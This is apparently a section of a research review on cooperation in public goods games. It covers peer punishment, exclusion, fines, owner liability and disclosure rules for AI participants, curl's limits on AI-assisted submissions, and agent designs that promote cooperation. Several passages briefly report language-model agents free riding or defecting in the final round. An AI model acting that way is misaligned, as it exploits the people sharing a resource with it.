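In an experiment Fehr and Gächter published in 2002, nobody met the same person twice, so punishers couldn't hope to gain from a free rider giving more in later rounds, as they might in a stable group. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the free rider, and only strangers could benefit if the free rider then gave more, as Gächter (2014) explains in *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order*. More than 80 percent of participants still punished someone at least once, and contributions rose over the six rounds.

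### Why a few punishers can be enough

If everyone else gives 20 tokens, a free rider earns 44, compared with 32 for giving 20 too. In the first experiment, three penalty points would reduce the 44 by 13.2 to 30.8, which is less than the free rider would earn by contributing. One person could impose this penalty for 4 tokens. If the selfish members expect her to do so, they contribute, and she spends nothing on punishment. The conditional cooperators then keep contributing because everyone else does.

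One punisher has much less power over a group that is already free riding. If she gives 20 tokens and the other three give nothing, she earns 8 and they earn 28 each. Assigning three punishment points to each of them would cost her 12 tokens, more than she has earned. A few punishers can therefore protect existing cooperation more easily than they can start it.

Punishment also becomes rarer once people believe in the threat. In a 50-round experiment described by Gächter, punishment was fairly common early on, but its frequency fell below 10 percent in the second half, while contributions stayed very high. In groups without punishment, contributions slowly declined.

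Peer punishment benefits the whole group, but only the punisher pays for it, so a person who cared only about money would never punish a stranger. Even members who contribute to the pot can leave the punishing to someone else, which economists call second-order free riding.

Even fair-minded people may leave punishment to others. The very fair-minded woman in the earlier example of Fehr and Schmidt's model has a λ of 1 and a β of 0.8. If each token she spends on punishment takes 3 from the free rider, punishing alone brings her 2 tokens closer to the free rider for each token spent, but leaves her 1 token further behind each of the two contributors who spend nothing. In the model these effects cancel out, so she has merely lost a token. If the other two contributors are also punishing, spending a token no longer leaves her behind them and she prefers to join in, so her willingness to punish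 is conditional, much like her willingness to contribute.

A person punishing alone needs each token she spends to take more from the free rider. If each token took 4, she would punish only if her λ were above 3, meaning she intensely disliked being behind. Gächter argues that second-order free riding is less of a problem in practice because people seem to punish out of anger, without calculating much. If so, whether people punish machines may depend on whether they get angry at them.

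### When punishment does harm

Punishment works less well in some places than in others. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the person punished. The table shows average contributions in eight of the cities.

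| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, the change was not statistically significant. The cities differed mainly in antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Students in some cities punished generous members as harshly as free riders. When punishment was possible, students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

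Much of this was probably revenge. After being penalized in one round, people used the next to punish members who had contributed more than they had. They did not know who had penalized them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. The students in each city can't represent a whole country, but the results show that giving a group the power to punish does not guarantee more cooperation.

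Punishment can also cost a group more than it gains. In this experiment, each token spent on punishment removes 4 tokens from the group's earnings, while each extra token contributed adds only 0.6. The group therefore needs almost 7 extra tokens of contributions to make up for each token spent. Most of the punishment comes early and the benefits build up later, so a short game can end before the group has recovered its costs.

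In Fehr and Gächter's stable groups, a single penalty could cancel more than a full round's gain from punishment. Members gave 9.5 tokens more with punishment than without it, which was worth about 23 tokens per round to a group of four. A free rider who had earned 44 tokens and received 6.8 penalty points would lose about 30 tokens, and the punishers would also have to pay for the points they assigned.

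### What punishing an AI agent requires

People can punish an agent only if they can tell what it did. In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, people saw only the total contribution, so nobody could have singled out the free-riding bot for punishment. But they would not have needed to track it from one round to the next. Fehr and Gächter shuffled the order of members on screen every round, so people could punish a member for that round's contribution but couldn't recognise the same member in the next.

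Gächter reviews experiments in which a contribution sometimes appeared on the screen as a refusal to contribute. People were too quick to punish and often punished contributors, and punishment raised cooperation less than when the screen was accurate. Similar mistakes about who did what seem likely when agents work through their owners' accounts, because a colleague may look responsible for something an agent did without asking.

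Punishment also works only if the agent takes the penalty into account when it chooses. An agent that maximises its earnings after penalties gains 0.6 from each token it keeps, so it will contribute if it expects to lose more than 0.6 per token kept, or more than 12 for keeping all 20. If it maximises only the tokens it keeps plus its share of the pot, no penalty will change its choice. A language-model agent might react to a penalty that appears in its prompt, depending on its training and its owner's instructions.

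If the agent's earnings go to its owner, a penalty costs the owner money, and the owner can change the agent's instructions. People may also be more willing to impose such a penalty, since Von Schenk and colleagues found that people reciprocated more when they knew that a human received the machine's earnings. But owners who rarely check their agents could lose money for some time before they find out why, and might then retaliate against the group.

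Finally, the agent must be able to change its behaviour. If three people each spend 2 tokens per round to punish a bot programmed to contribute nothing, they take 18 tokens from it each round. After ten rounds, they have spent 60 tokens and the bot still contributes nothing. Its lower earnings may satisfy someone who hates to see a free rider get ahead. Punishing the bot might also reassure the other people that the group still disapproves of free riding, although none of the experiments described here tested that.

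Some language-model agents, such as GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's tests, may be as hard to discipline as this bot. A penalty could work better on Gemini 3 Pro, which defected in the last round, because people can still punish it after the last contribution. In Fehr and Gächter's stable groups, people gave 18.2 tokens in the final round, apparently because they still expected others to punish them. It is unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro would respond to the same threat.

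People usually can't tell in advance what kind of agent they are dealing with. They could punish it once or twice and stop if it doesn't change. Among people, a threat becomes more credible when the punisher carries it out every time, but continuing to punish a bot that can't respond only adds to the punisher's losses.

### How readily people punish machines

People seem to find it acceptable to punish machines. Rejecting an unfair offer in a bargaining game is a form of punishment, because it costs both players money. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human.

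Approving of punishment doesn't always lead people to punish, however. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas that Harrell and Traeger studied, the only way to punish a partner was to stop cooperating. People cooperated less with bots overall, but when the partner always defected, by the seventh round they were cooperating more with a bot than with a supposed human. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or may have accepted behaviour from it that they would not accept from a person.

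### Rewards and punishments with supposed machines

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, tested whether peer sanctions could remove the machine penalty. Their 1,988 online participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens per round and a return of 0.4. Participants in some groups correctly believed that the other three members were human, while those in other groups believed that the other three were computer programs. Every member was a person, so unusual behaviour by a program could not explain any difference between the groups.

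The game had five versions. In the first, people saw only the group's total after each round. In the second, they saw what each member had contributed. In the other three, they could also respond to each member. One of these versions allowed only rewards, one only punishments, and one either. A reward cost the sender 4 tokens and gave the recipient 12, while a punishment cost the sender 4 and took 12 from the recipient. The table shows how much larger contributions were when people believed the others were human, and how often people used each sanction.

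| Version | Gap in contributions, 95% confidence interval | Rewards: human partners / supposed machines | Punishments: human partners / supposed machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens | – | – |
| Individual contributions | 1.5 to 5.8 | – | – |
| Rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 | 73% / 47% | – |
| Punishments | 1.0 to 4.2 | – | 2% / 4% |
| Rewards and punishments | −1.5 to 2.3 | 46% / 31% | 3% / 4% |

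Punishment alone and rewards alone each increased contributions in groups of supposed machines. But each also increased contributions in groups of known humans, so the gap between the two kinds of group remained. When both punishment and rewards were available, people with supposed machine partners gave 1.8 tokens more than when only one was, and Makovi and colleagues no longer found a clear gap.

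Makovi and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how people responded to rewards. When only rewards were available, people who received two or three from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if testing whether they could earn the same rewards for less. People with human partners gave about the same amount as before. This difference disappeared when punishment was also possible, even though people rarely used it. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

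Punishments and rewards together may have been no better than punishments alone at closing the gap. Judging by the middle of each interval, the gap was about 2.6 tokens with punishments alone and 0.4 with both, but the difference of 2.2 tokens has an approximate confidence interval from −0.3 to 4.7. The gap also narrowed partly because the human groups gave about 1 token less with both tools than with one, although that drop could be due to chance. Makovi and colleagues also recruited people for different conditions on different days, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

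Each reward creates a net 8 tokens, an advantage that punishments lack. If all four members reward each other, each spends 12 tokens a round and receives 36, a gain of 24. That is twice what each would gain if everyone contributed fully to the pot. Average bonuses were $2.95 when people could see individual contributions but not respond to them, $3.05 with punishments and $4.21 with rewards. Punishment raised contributions but left people only slightly richer, while much of the profit from rewards probably came from exchanging them. A reward given to a machine whose earnings go to nobody would not have this advantage.

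The experiment also can't show whether sanctions would work on a real AI free rider. The supposed machines were people who saw their penalties, disliked losing money and could contribute more in the next round, so they met every requirement for punishment to work. A bot that always gave nothing would have met only the requirement that people could see its contributions.

People in the experiment contributed more in response to sanctions that they thought came from machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* also found that people considered it no less appropriate for a machine to reject an offer than for a human. AI agents might therefore be able to help enforce a norm if they used sanctions, but in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, language models punished less than people do.

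In the first version, Makovi and colleagues also told some groups that only one or two of the other three members were machines. These groups contributed as much as those who believed everyone was human. This result fits the small effect of the AI label in Mutzner and colleagues' groups and suggests that having a few machines in a group does not necessarily make people less generous from the start. But the comparison was exploratory, and because the "machines" behaved like ordinary people, it does not show how people would respond to a few machines that free ride.

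### Less willingness to punish other people

An unfair AI agent could also weaken punishment between people. In *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024), people received and accepted an unfair allocation of money or tasks from either an AI or a human. In a second game, they could give up some of their own reward to punish a different player, a human who had acted unfairly.

| Experiment | Participants | Punished after unfair treatment by a human | Punished after unfair treatment by an AI |
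|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 87.7% | 77.8% |
| 2b, a year after its release | 521 | 84.4% | 74.2% |
| 3, with real payments in the second game | 1,004 | 77.4% | 64.0% |

People punished less often after unfair treatment by an AI in all four experiments. In the third, the unfair allocation was of time and the later choice was about money, so the effect carried over to a different kind of decision.

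The rates were much higher after the first experiment, probably because the option that punished the unfair player now also rewarded a fair one. The smaller percentages in Experiment 1 are therefore the cleaner measure of willingness to punish, and the later ones may partly reflect less willingness to reward fairness.

Harrell and Traeger point out that nobody in these experiments dealt with a fair or neutral AI, so any contact with a machine might have had the same effect, perhaps by making people less empathetic. As in Harrell and Traeger's own experiments, the comparison also can't show whether the AI made people more tolerant of unfairness or the unfair human made them less tolerant than usual.

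Zhang and colleagues found evidence that people blamed the AI less than the human, and that this reduced their desire to punish injustice. *For Me or Against Me* reports a similar reaction in six other experiments. People considered an unfavourable decision fairer when it came from an AI, because they saw the AI as unemotional. The difference shrank when the researchers drew attention to biases in AI. People might therefore blame an agent more if they knew its owner had told it to put the owner's interests first.

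A small drop in willingness to punish could noticeably weaken deterrence. Suppose three contributors independently decide whether to punish a human free rider, and each punishes as often as participants did in Experiment 1. The chance that at least one of them punishes would be 46 percent after unfair treatment by a human, but only 31 percent after unfair treatment by an AI. If the free rider gains 12 tokens, the penalty needed to make free riding unprofitable would rise from about 26 tokens to about 39, which is most of the 44 tokens that a free rider can earn in a round.

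## Exclusion, central enforcement and rules for AI participants

Peer punishment depends on people who are willing to pay for it. A group can also protect itself with rules that let members cut off a free rider or leave for a group with stricter rules, that fine anyone who withholds money, or that set conditions for admitting AI agents. Some of these measures work even against a bot that never changes its behaviour.

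### Moving to a group with sanctions

In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, twelve people played together for 30 rounds. In each round, everyone first chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. They then received 20 tokens each and played the public goods game with whoever had made the same choice. Contributions to the pot grew by 60 percent. Finally, everyone received another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend on each other. Each token spent either gave the recipient 1 token or took away 3.

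Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, give these averages for the original 84 participants.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the group with sanctions | 37% | 93% |
| Contribution with sanctions | 13.0 | 19.3 |
| Contribution without sanctions | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Earnings with sanctions | 39.2 | 51.4 |
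| Earnings without sanctions | 44.3 | 41.9 |

By the last round only six people remained without sanctions, so their average means little, and the original report puts it at zero.

At first, free riders in the group without sanctions earned the most, because they shared a pot with some contributors. That pot shrank as people left. From the fifth round on, people who gave at least 15 tokens under sanctions earned more than people who gave 5 or fewer without sanctions, so even a selfish person had a reason to move. Of those who moved, 27 percent went from giving nothing in one round to giving all 20 tokens in the next.

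Members still had to punish each other, but doing so barely reduced their earnings once nearly everyone contributed. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned about 1 percent less than those who didn't.

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. At every location, people gave more in the last round with sanctions than without them. The full result, which also required most people to choose sanctions and to earn more under them, held in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford only 64 percent chose sanctions by the end, and in Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was not statistically significant.

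An AI agent that maximises its earnings would have the same reasons as a selfish person to move and contribute. A bot that never gives could follow the contributors. If eleven people give 20 tokens each and the bot gives nothing, every member gets 29.3 tokens from the pot, compared with 32 if all twelve contribute. Punishing the bot would not bring back the missing tokens, so the people would need a way to keep it out. Some of the language models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested often avoided the group with sanctions, so people in that group would not have needed to exclude them.

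### Cutting ties with free riders

People can stop sharing code, favours or a budget with a free rider, though they can't exclude one from clean air. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested this kind of exclusion in networks of 16 people. In each round, a player cooperated either with all of their neighbours or with none. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents.

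Suppose a cooperator has four cooperating neighbours and one free rider. She receives 40 cents and pays 25, so she earns 15. If she drops the free rider, she earns 20, and he loses the 10 cents he was getting from her. A free rider with five cooperating neighbours earns 50 cents per round, but with only two he earns 20, less than the 25 cents a cooperator earns with five. Cutting a tie therefore raises the cooperator's earnings immediately, and free riding becomes less profitable than cooperating once enough cooperators have left.

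Players could see what each neighbour had just done, but in each round only about 5 percent of the pairs got a chance to form or break a tie. Shirado and Christakis then added 16 bots, each linked to one person. The bots always cooperated, and in three versions of the experiment they also offered that person an extra chance to change a tie with another human, which the person could decline. The table shows the share of people who cooperated.

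| What the bots offered | First round | Round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a randomly chosen tie | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a tie with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that only cooperated, or that copied their neighbour's last choice, did not stop the decline.

Introducing people to cooperators backfired because defectors could accept the introductions too, which gave them more people to exploit. People were more likely to cooperate when they had more cooperating neighbours, but less likely when they had more neighbours overall. Offers to cut ties with defectors reduced the number of connections at first, but people later formed new ones. Cooperators ended up clustered together and gradually came to earn more than defectors.

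Each version had only eight groups, and the most successful version started with the lowest cooperation, so it had the most room to improve. Its gain was still clearly larger than those of the other versions. The gain also appeared in further groups where people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots.

A single bot with five ties was enough to raise cooperation in another eight groups. It left defectors and looked for cooperators, then offered them the chance to drop any defectors among their neighbours. It introduced them to more cooperators only when they had no defectors left to drop.

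In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) had more success with a gentler approach to defectors. They used trial and error in simulated games to train a planner, a program that takes the whole network as input and recommends which ties to make or break. They tested it on groups of 16 people who played 15 rounds with the same payoffs and could reject its recommendations. About 70 percent of people cooperated at the start. By the end, cooperation had fallen to 42.8 percent in networks that never changed, 57.0 percent with random recommendations, and 61.2 percent with a planner that separated defectors from cooperators. With the trained planner, it rose to 77.7 percent.

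The trained planner nearly always recommended breaking ties between two defectors. Early in the game, it often connected defectors to cooperators, so a typical defector had a few neighbours, almost all of whom cooperated. Later, it recommended cutting more of these ties. Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so lost income can't be the whole reason people started to cooperate. McKee and colleagues also wrote a simple set of rules that imitated the planner, and it worked about as well. These rules recommended cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector 5 percent of the time in the first round and 72 percent of the time by the last.

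Introductions to cooperators helped in one experiment and did harm in the other, possibly because the planner kept defectors' neighbourhoods small, while the bots only added ties. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

The best approach to an AI free rider depends on whether the agent can change. Suppose a cooperator has 15 rounds left and gives a free-riding neighbour three rounds to improve, which costs her 15 cents. If the neighbour then cooperates for the remaining 12 rounds, she earns 60 cents from the tie, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance of this is above 25 percent. For a bot with a fixed rule, the chance is zero. The planner learned from simulated players that McKee and colleagues had fitted to human data, so it might be far too patient with such a bot. Cutting ties at least limits the damage, whether or not the agent can change.

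### A standing fine

Under a standing fine, the group decides in advance how much a member pays for withholding a token, and an administrator collects the money every time. Enforcement doesn't depend on anyone getting angry, and a free rider can work out the cost before choosing. Members also have less reason to take revenge on each other.

If the fine is f per token withheld, a member's payoff in the public goods game becomes

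πᵢ = E − gᵢ + α × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) − f × (E − gᵢ)

As with peer penalties, contributing earns more than keeping tokens whenever the fine per token kept is above 1 − α, which is 0.6 when the return α is 0.4. At a fine of 0.7, a member who keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute everything earns 44 − 14 = 30, compared with 32 for contributing. Contributing earns more whatever the others do, so full contribution is the dominant strategy for any agent that maximises its earnings after fines.

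An administrator who catches only some free riding has to set a higher fine. If the probability of detection is q, the expected fine is q × f, so f must exceed 0.6/q.

| Chance of detection | Fine per token must exceed | Fine for keeping all 20 must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 12 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 24 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 48 |
| 10% | 6 | 120 |

A free rider earns at most 44 tokens in a round. If the chance of detection is below about 27 percent, one round's earnings can't cover the necessary fine, and the group would need a deposit or a claim on someone else's money.

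Fining contributors by mistake also raises the fine needed to deter free riding. Suppose the administrator catches half of the free riders but wrongly fines a tenth of the full contributors. Contributing then lowers the chance of a fine by only 40 percentage points, so the fine for keeping everything has to exceed 30 tokens, compared with 24 without these mistakes. Full contributors lose about 3 tokens per round on average to wrongful fines.

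Enforcement must also be worth its cost. Getting one agent to contribute 20 tokens instead of nothing raises the group's earnings from 116 tokens to 128. If checking one member's records costs 4 tokens, checking all four costs 16, more than the 12 the group gains. Checking one member at random costs only 4, but the fine must then exceed 48 to deter the agent. Peer punishment, by contrast, costs nothing in a round when everyone contributes. Inspections are more worthwhile if they also stop the people in the group from giving less.

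Somebody has to pay the administrator, so second-order free riding can return if people leave that payment to others. In an experiment called the Mutual Aid game, groups adopted a jointly funded penalty only if it also punished people who didn't help to fund it.

A fine cannot make a bot contribute if its rule is to give nothing, but the money can compensate the other members. When such a bot replaces a full contributor, each of the three people earns 24 tokens instead of 32. A fine of 24 tokens, divided among them, brings each back to 32 and leaves the bot with 20. If the administrator divided the money among all four members, the bot would get a quarter of its fine back. The fine would then have to exceed 0.8 tokens for each token withheld to deter an agent that does respond to money.

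### When the agent has an owner

Like a peer penalty, a fine on an agent can cost its owner money, and the owner can then change the agent's instructions. But the owner may be able to avoid the fine by abandoning the account and opening a new one. A group can prevent this by requiring a deposit before the agent joins, or an identifier that ties every agent to a person or company.

The group could also make owners liable for the damage their agents cause. Each token an agent withholds gains its owner 0.6 but deprives the other three members of 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total. If a successful claim makes the owner repay the 1.2, withholding loses the owner money on average as long as more than half of claims succeed. Owners would be liable even if they never told the agent to be selfish, so they would have a reason to test an agent before using it and again after each update.

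Limits on the number of agents are harder to justify from the payoffs alone. An owner with two agents in a group of four gets back 0.8 for each token either agent contributes, so the owner loses only 0.2. With three agents, the owner gets back 1.2 and profits from contributing. But this favours cooperation only if the agents maximise their owner's combined earnings. If each agent maximises its own earnings, it still loses 0.6 for each token it contributes, and the group has more free riders.

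The case for limiting the total share of AI members rests on how people react to members who never give. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, with a return of 0.4, four such members are enough to end cooperation in a group of 20. The group could therefore risk at most three AI members, and even that assumes the people in it are extremely fair-minded. Such a cap would also exclude agents that contribute.

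### Disclosure and identity

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Neither law requires the bot to name its owner, so a group that wants to fine or sue the owner needs its own rule.

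Disclosure helps a group identify which member is free riding, but people may also cooperate less once they know that a member is a machine. If each of three people gave 2.14 tokens less, the drop that Atella-Suri and Kube measured when others might be using AI, the agent would have to contribute 6.4 tokens more to keep the pot the same size. Disclosure would be worth this loss if it allowed the group to enforce a fine that raised the agent's contribution from zero to 20 tokens, but not if the group did nothing with the information.

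A group can get much of the benefit without a prominent label. Members could see a permanent pseudonym for each participant while the administrator keeps a private list of owners. People could then avoid a participant with a bad record, and the administrator would know whom to charge. Human groups playing a public goods game called Clean Up succeeded when players could identify one another and track reputations, but failed when players were anonymous. Where the law requires people to be told they are dealing with an AI, the pseudonym would need a label. Shirado and Christakis's result suggests that a label need not do much harm when the bot is visibly useful.

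### Open-source projects and the flood of submissions

Open-source software projects have had to try several of these rules. They publish their code for anyone to use, and many accept corrections and bug reports from strangers. Their maintainers, often volunteers, have limited time to check these submissions. AI tools can produce a submission in seconds, so a sender can now use up a lot of this shared time with almost no effort. Most of the senders described here are people using AI tools, so they resemble the owners of agents more than independent agents.

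The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, changed its rules repeatedly in 2026.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 January | Stopped paying for reports of security flaws |
| 1 March | Moved reporting back to its earlier platform, still without payment |
| July | Accepted no security reports for the whole month |
| October | Limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed code changes) |
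| 26 October | Began requiring people to report less serious flaws in public |

Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the payments began in April 2019 and paid researchers more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In earlier years more than 15 percent of reports were correct, but from 2025 fewer than 5 percent were. The project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments to remove the incentive to invent flaws.

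According to Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of correct reports had recovered to 15 to 16 percent in April, although nearly all reporters were now using AI. Stenberg attributes the recovery to better AI tools rather than the end of the payments, and more than 20 other projects confirmed the same trend.

The reports curl received improved, but handling them took more work. They arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that were correct roughly tripled. On these figures, curl had roughly six times as many real flaws to fix and about 80 percent more false reports to reject. Even senders who act in good faith can overload a shared resource when each ignores the total load.

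The July pause gave the maintainers some relief. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg describes a month with one report, sent to a private email address, and no known emergency. But by October about ten reports were arriving a day. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explained that publishing the less serious ones would let outsiders help assess and fix them.

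Stenberg had also tried asking reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans did not work well either, because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. The limit on pull requests does not rely on disclosure, because it applies whether or not the contributor uses AI (Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). Someone with several accounts could still get around it.

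GitHub, the website that hosts curl and many other projects, has added tools that rely more on a contributor's record. Chiang reports that since June maintainers have been able to limit how many pull requests each user has open. Since October they can automatically exempt accounts that are old enough or have had enough changes accepted. The limit still applies to new accounts, so it also restricts honest newcomers, and someone who opens several accounts gets a separate limit for each.

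By 20 November 2026, the tracking site Open Source Says No listed 221 projects with AI policies, and 24 of them banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accepted AI help with conditions, such as disclosure or human review. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that the projects tldraw and Flue refuse all pull requests from outsiders and have their maintainers' own agents write the changes. This stops the flood of outside pull requests, but it also excludes people who would have made useful contributions.

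All of this evidence is observational. Projects usually changed their rules when they were already overloaded, and AI tools were improving at the same time. In at least one project, contributions improved for reasons that had little to do with restrictions. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that 80 percent of SwiftTerm's pull requests involve AI, and says that over the past year they went from mostly wrong to roughly right.

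The limits at curl haven't obviously driven newcomers away either. According to the 5 December 2026 issue of *Daniel's week*, the project accepted code from more people in 2026 than in any earlier year, including a record number of first-time authors. Stenberg thinks many of them had help and encouragement from AI. But the limit of two open pull requests had been in place for only about six weeks by then.

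## Agents designed to return cooperation

Fines and exclusion deal with an agent that already withholds its money. People who build an agent, or let one into their group, can also choose how it behaves from the start. In several theoretical models, an agent that always contributes gives the other players no reason to contribute. Agents that cooperate only with cooperators are better at getting others to contribute in these models, because contributing earns the agents' cooperation. Experiments with people only partly support this.

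### How copying changes the incentive

In Hintze and Adami's simulation, agents that always cooperated left the players' incentive unchanged. The simulation also tested two other agent policies. The 1,024 players took turns as the central player in a group with four neighbours, some of whom were agents. Each contributor gave up 1 unit, and the pot was multiplied by r and split equally among all five members. Only the central player's score counted. Players got back r/5 of each unit they contributed, so contributing lowered a player's score unless r was at least 5.

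Under one policy, each player controlled how often the agents around it cooperated. The players soon evolved to make their agents contribute every time, but kept defecting themselves until the multiplier reached 5. *Study asks*, a Michigan State University news article about the research, describes this as making the situation worse. In the preprint, however, that threshold didn't change, and the agents' own contributions raised total cooperation.

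The players set their agents to contribute generously because the contributions came out of the agents' payoffs, not the players'. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who could program other people's cars to let them merge, since the driver loses nothing when the other cars wait. If the contributions came out of the owner's payoff instead, the owner would lose 1 − r/5 on each unit, where r is the multiplier, and would set the agent to give nothing whenever r was below 5.

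Under the other policy, agents copied the central player. Let k be the number of neighbours, ρ the share of them that are agents, and M the number of other human players who cooperate. A central player who cooperates is joined by ρk agents and earns

r × (M + ρk + 1)/(k + 1) − 1

A central player who defects loses the agents' contributions too, and earns

r × M/(k + 1)

M cancels out when one payoff is subtracted from the other, so what the other people do makes no difference. Cooperating pays at least as well as defecting if

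r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

With four neighbours, this gives the following thresholds.

| Share of neighbours that are copying agents | Multiplier at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

The simulated players started to cooperate at about these multipliers. In the four-player game with a return of 0.4 per token, a player who contributed a token would get back another 0.4 for each agent that copied the contribution. One copying agent would cut the player's net loss per token from 0.6 to 0.2, and two would turn it into a gain of 0.2.

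These figures assume that the agents copy one person. The model can assume this because only one player's score counts in each game, but a real group has several people sharing one pot. An agent that contributes to that pot can't copy both a generous person and a stingy one. If it matches the average of the h people in the group, each token a person gives returns r/h tokens to that person, who therefore gains by giving only when the multiplier r exceeds h. With four people and one agent, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 4.

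This may explain why Mutzner and colleagues found no clear benefit from a bot that matched the group's average. Their groups had three people and a multiplier of 1.5, so the bot raised a person's eventual return on each token they gave from 0.375 to 0.5, and they still lost half the token.

### How many agents a network needs

An agent can respond to each person separately if people deal with each other in pairs. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) analyses a network in which everyone has k neighbours and either cooperates with all of them or defects against all of them. Cooperating costs c per neighbour and gives each neighbour a benefit of b. Agents occupy randomly chosen positions and follow a fixed policy.

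People occasionally copy the behaviour of a human neighbour, and are slightly more likely to copy one who has earned more. Cooperators therefore tend to end up beside other cooperators, who help them. Without agents, this clustering makes cooperation more common than defection in the long run if the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, is greater than the number of neighbours, k. A benefit of twice the cost does not meet this condition when each person has four neighbours.

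Let p be the share of positions that agents hold, and D the extra amount a person earns from an agent by cooperating with it instead of defecting. For this game, Fu and colleagues' formula favours cooperation when

b − kc + p(k − 1)(c + D) > 0

The table lists the thresholds from this formula for four kinds of agent. Fu and colleagues give the thresholds for tit-for-tat and neutral agents, and the other two follow from the same formula.

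| Agent | D | Last term of the formula | Minimum share if k = 4 and b = 2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat: rewards cooperators, gives defectors nothing | b − c | p(k − 1)b | 1/3 |
| Neutral: neither gives nor takes | 0 | p(k − 1)c | 2/3 |
| Always cooperates | −c | 0 | No share is enough |
| Always defects | −c | 0 | No share is enough |

A person who meets an always-cooperating agent earns b − c by cooperating and b by defecting. With an always-defecting agent, the same choices earn −c and 0. Cooperating lowers the person's payoff by c either way, so the term containing the agents' share disappears. In this model, both kinds of agent weaken the effect of payoffs, because people have fewer human neighbours to learn from, but neither moves people towards its own behaviour.

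Neutral agents help because cooperating with them doesn't reduce a cooperator's payoff, as cooperating with the neighbours they replace would. Tit-for-tat agents also add to cooperators' payoffs, so half as many are needed in this example.

A third of the network is still a lot of agents. In Fu and colleagues' main simulations, where the benefit is 3.5 times the cost, about 5 percent of the network is enough if the agents play tit-for-tat, and 17 percent if they are neutral. A few agents can therefore make a group cooperate only where cooperation almost sustains itself already.

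Adding agents beyond a certain point reduces cooperation. With four neighbours and a benefit of twice the cost, the formula gives the most cooperation when tit-for-tat agents hold about 59 percent of positions. Past that point, cooperators have trouble forming clusters, and defectors have few cooperating people to copy. As the share of agents approaches 100 percent, cooperation among the remaining people falls back to 50 percent, the level expected by chance. The formula becomes less accurate once agents outnumber people.

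All of this assumes that people never copy an agent. In an extension by Fu and colleagues, people can copy agents too, so an agent can spread its behaviour even if it leaves the payoffs unchanged.

In the model, a selfish agent's effect depends on whether people see a machine as an example to follow, and the difference could be drastic. If people copied agents as well as each other and never tried anything new on their own, a single agent that always defected would eventually lead everyone to defect. Cooperators could copy it at any time, but once everyone was defecting, there would be no cooperator left to copy. A single agent that always cooperated would have the opposite effect. In a large network, either outcome might take far too long to matter.

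*Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (2023) also compares models with and without imitation of agents. Without imitation, agents with fixed behaviour had little effect in games where one choice is always the most profitable, such as keeping one's tokens in the public goods game.

Firm agents also did more than generous ones to promote fairness in a bargaining model. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), some agents always offered a fair division of money and others refused unfair offers. When payoffs only weakly influenced which strategies were copied, a single agent that refused unfair offers made it possible for the population to become fully fair, while a single agent that made fair offers did not.

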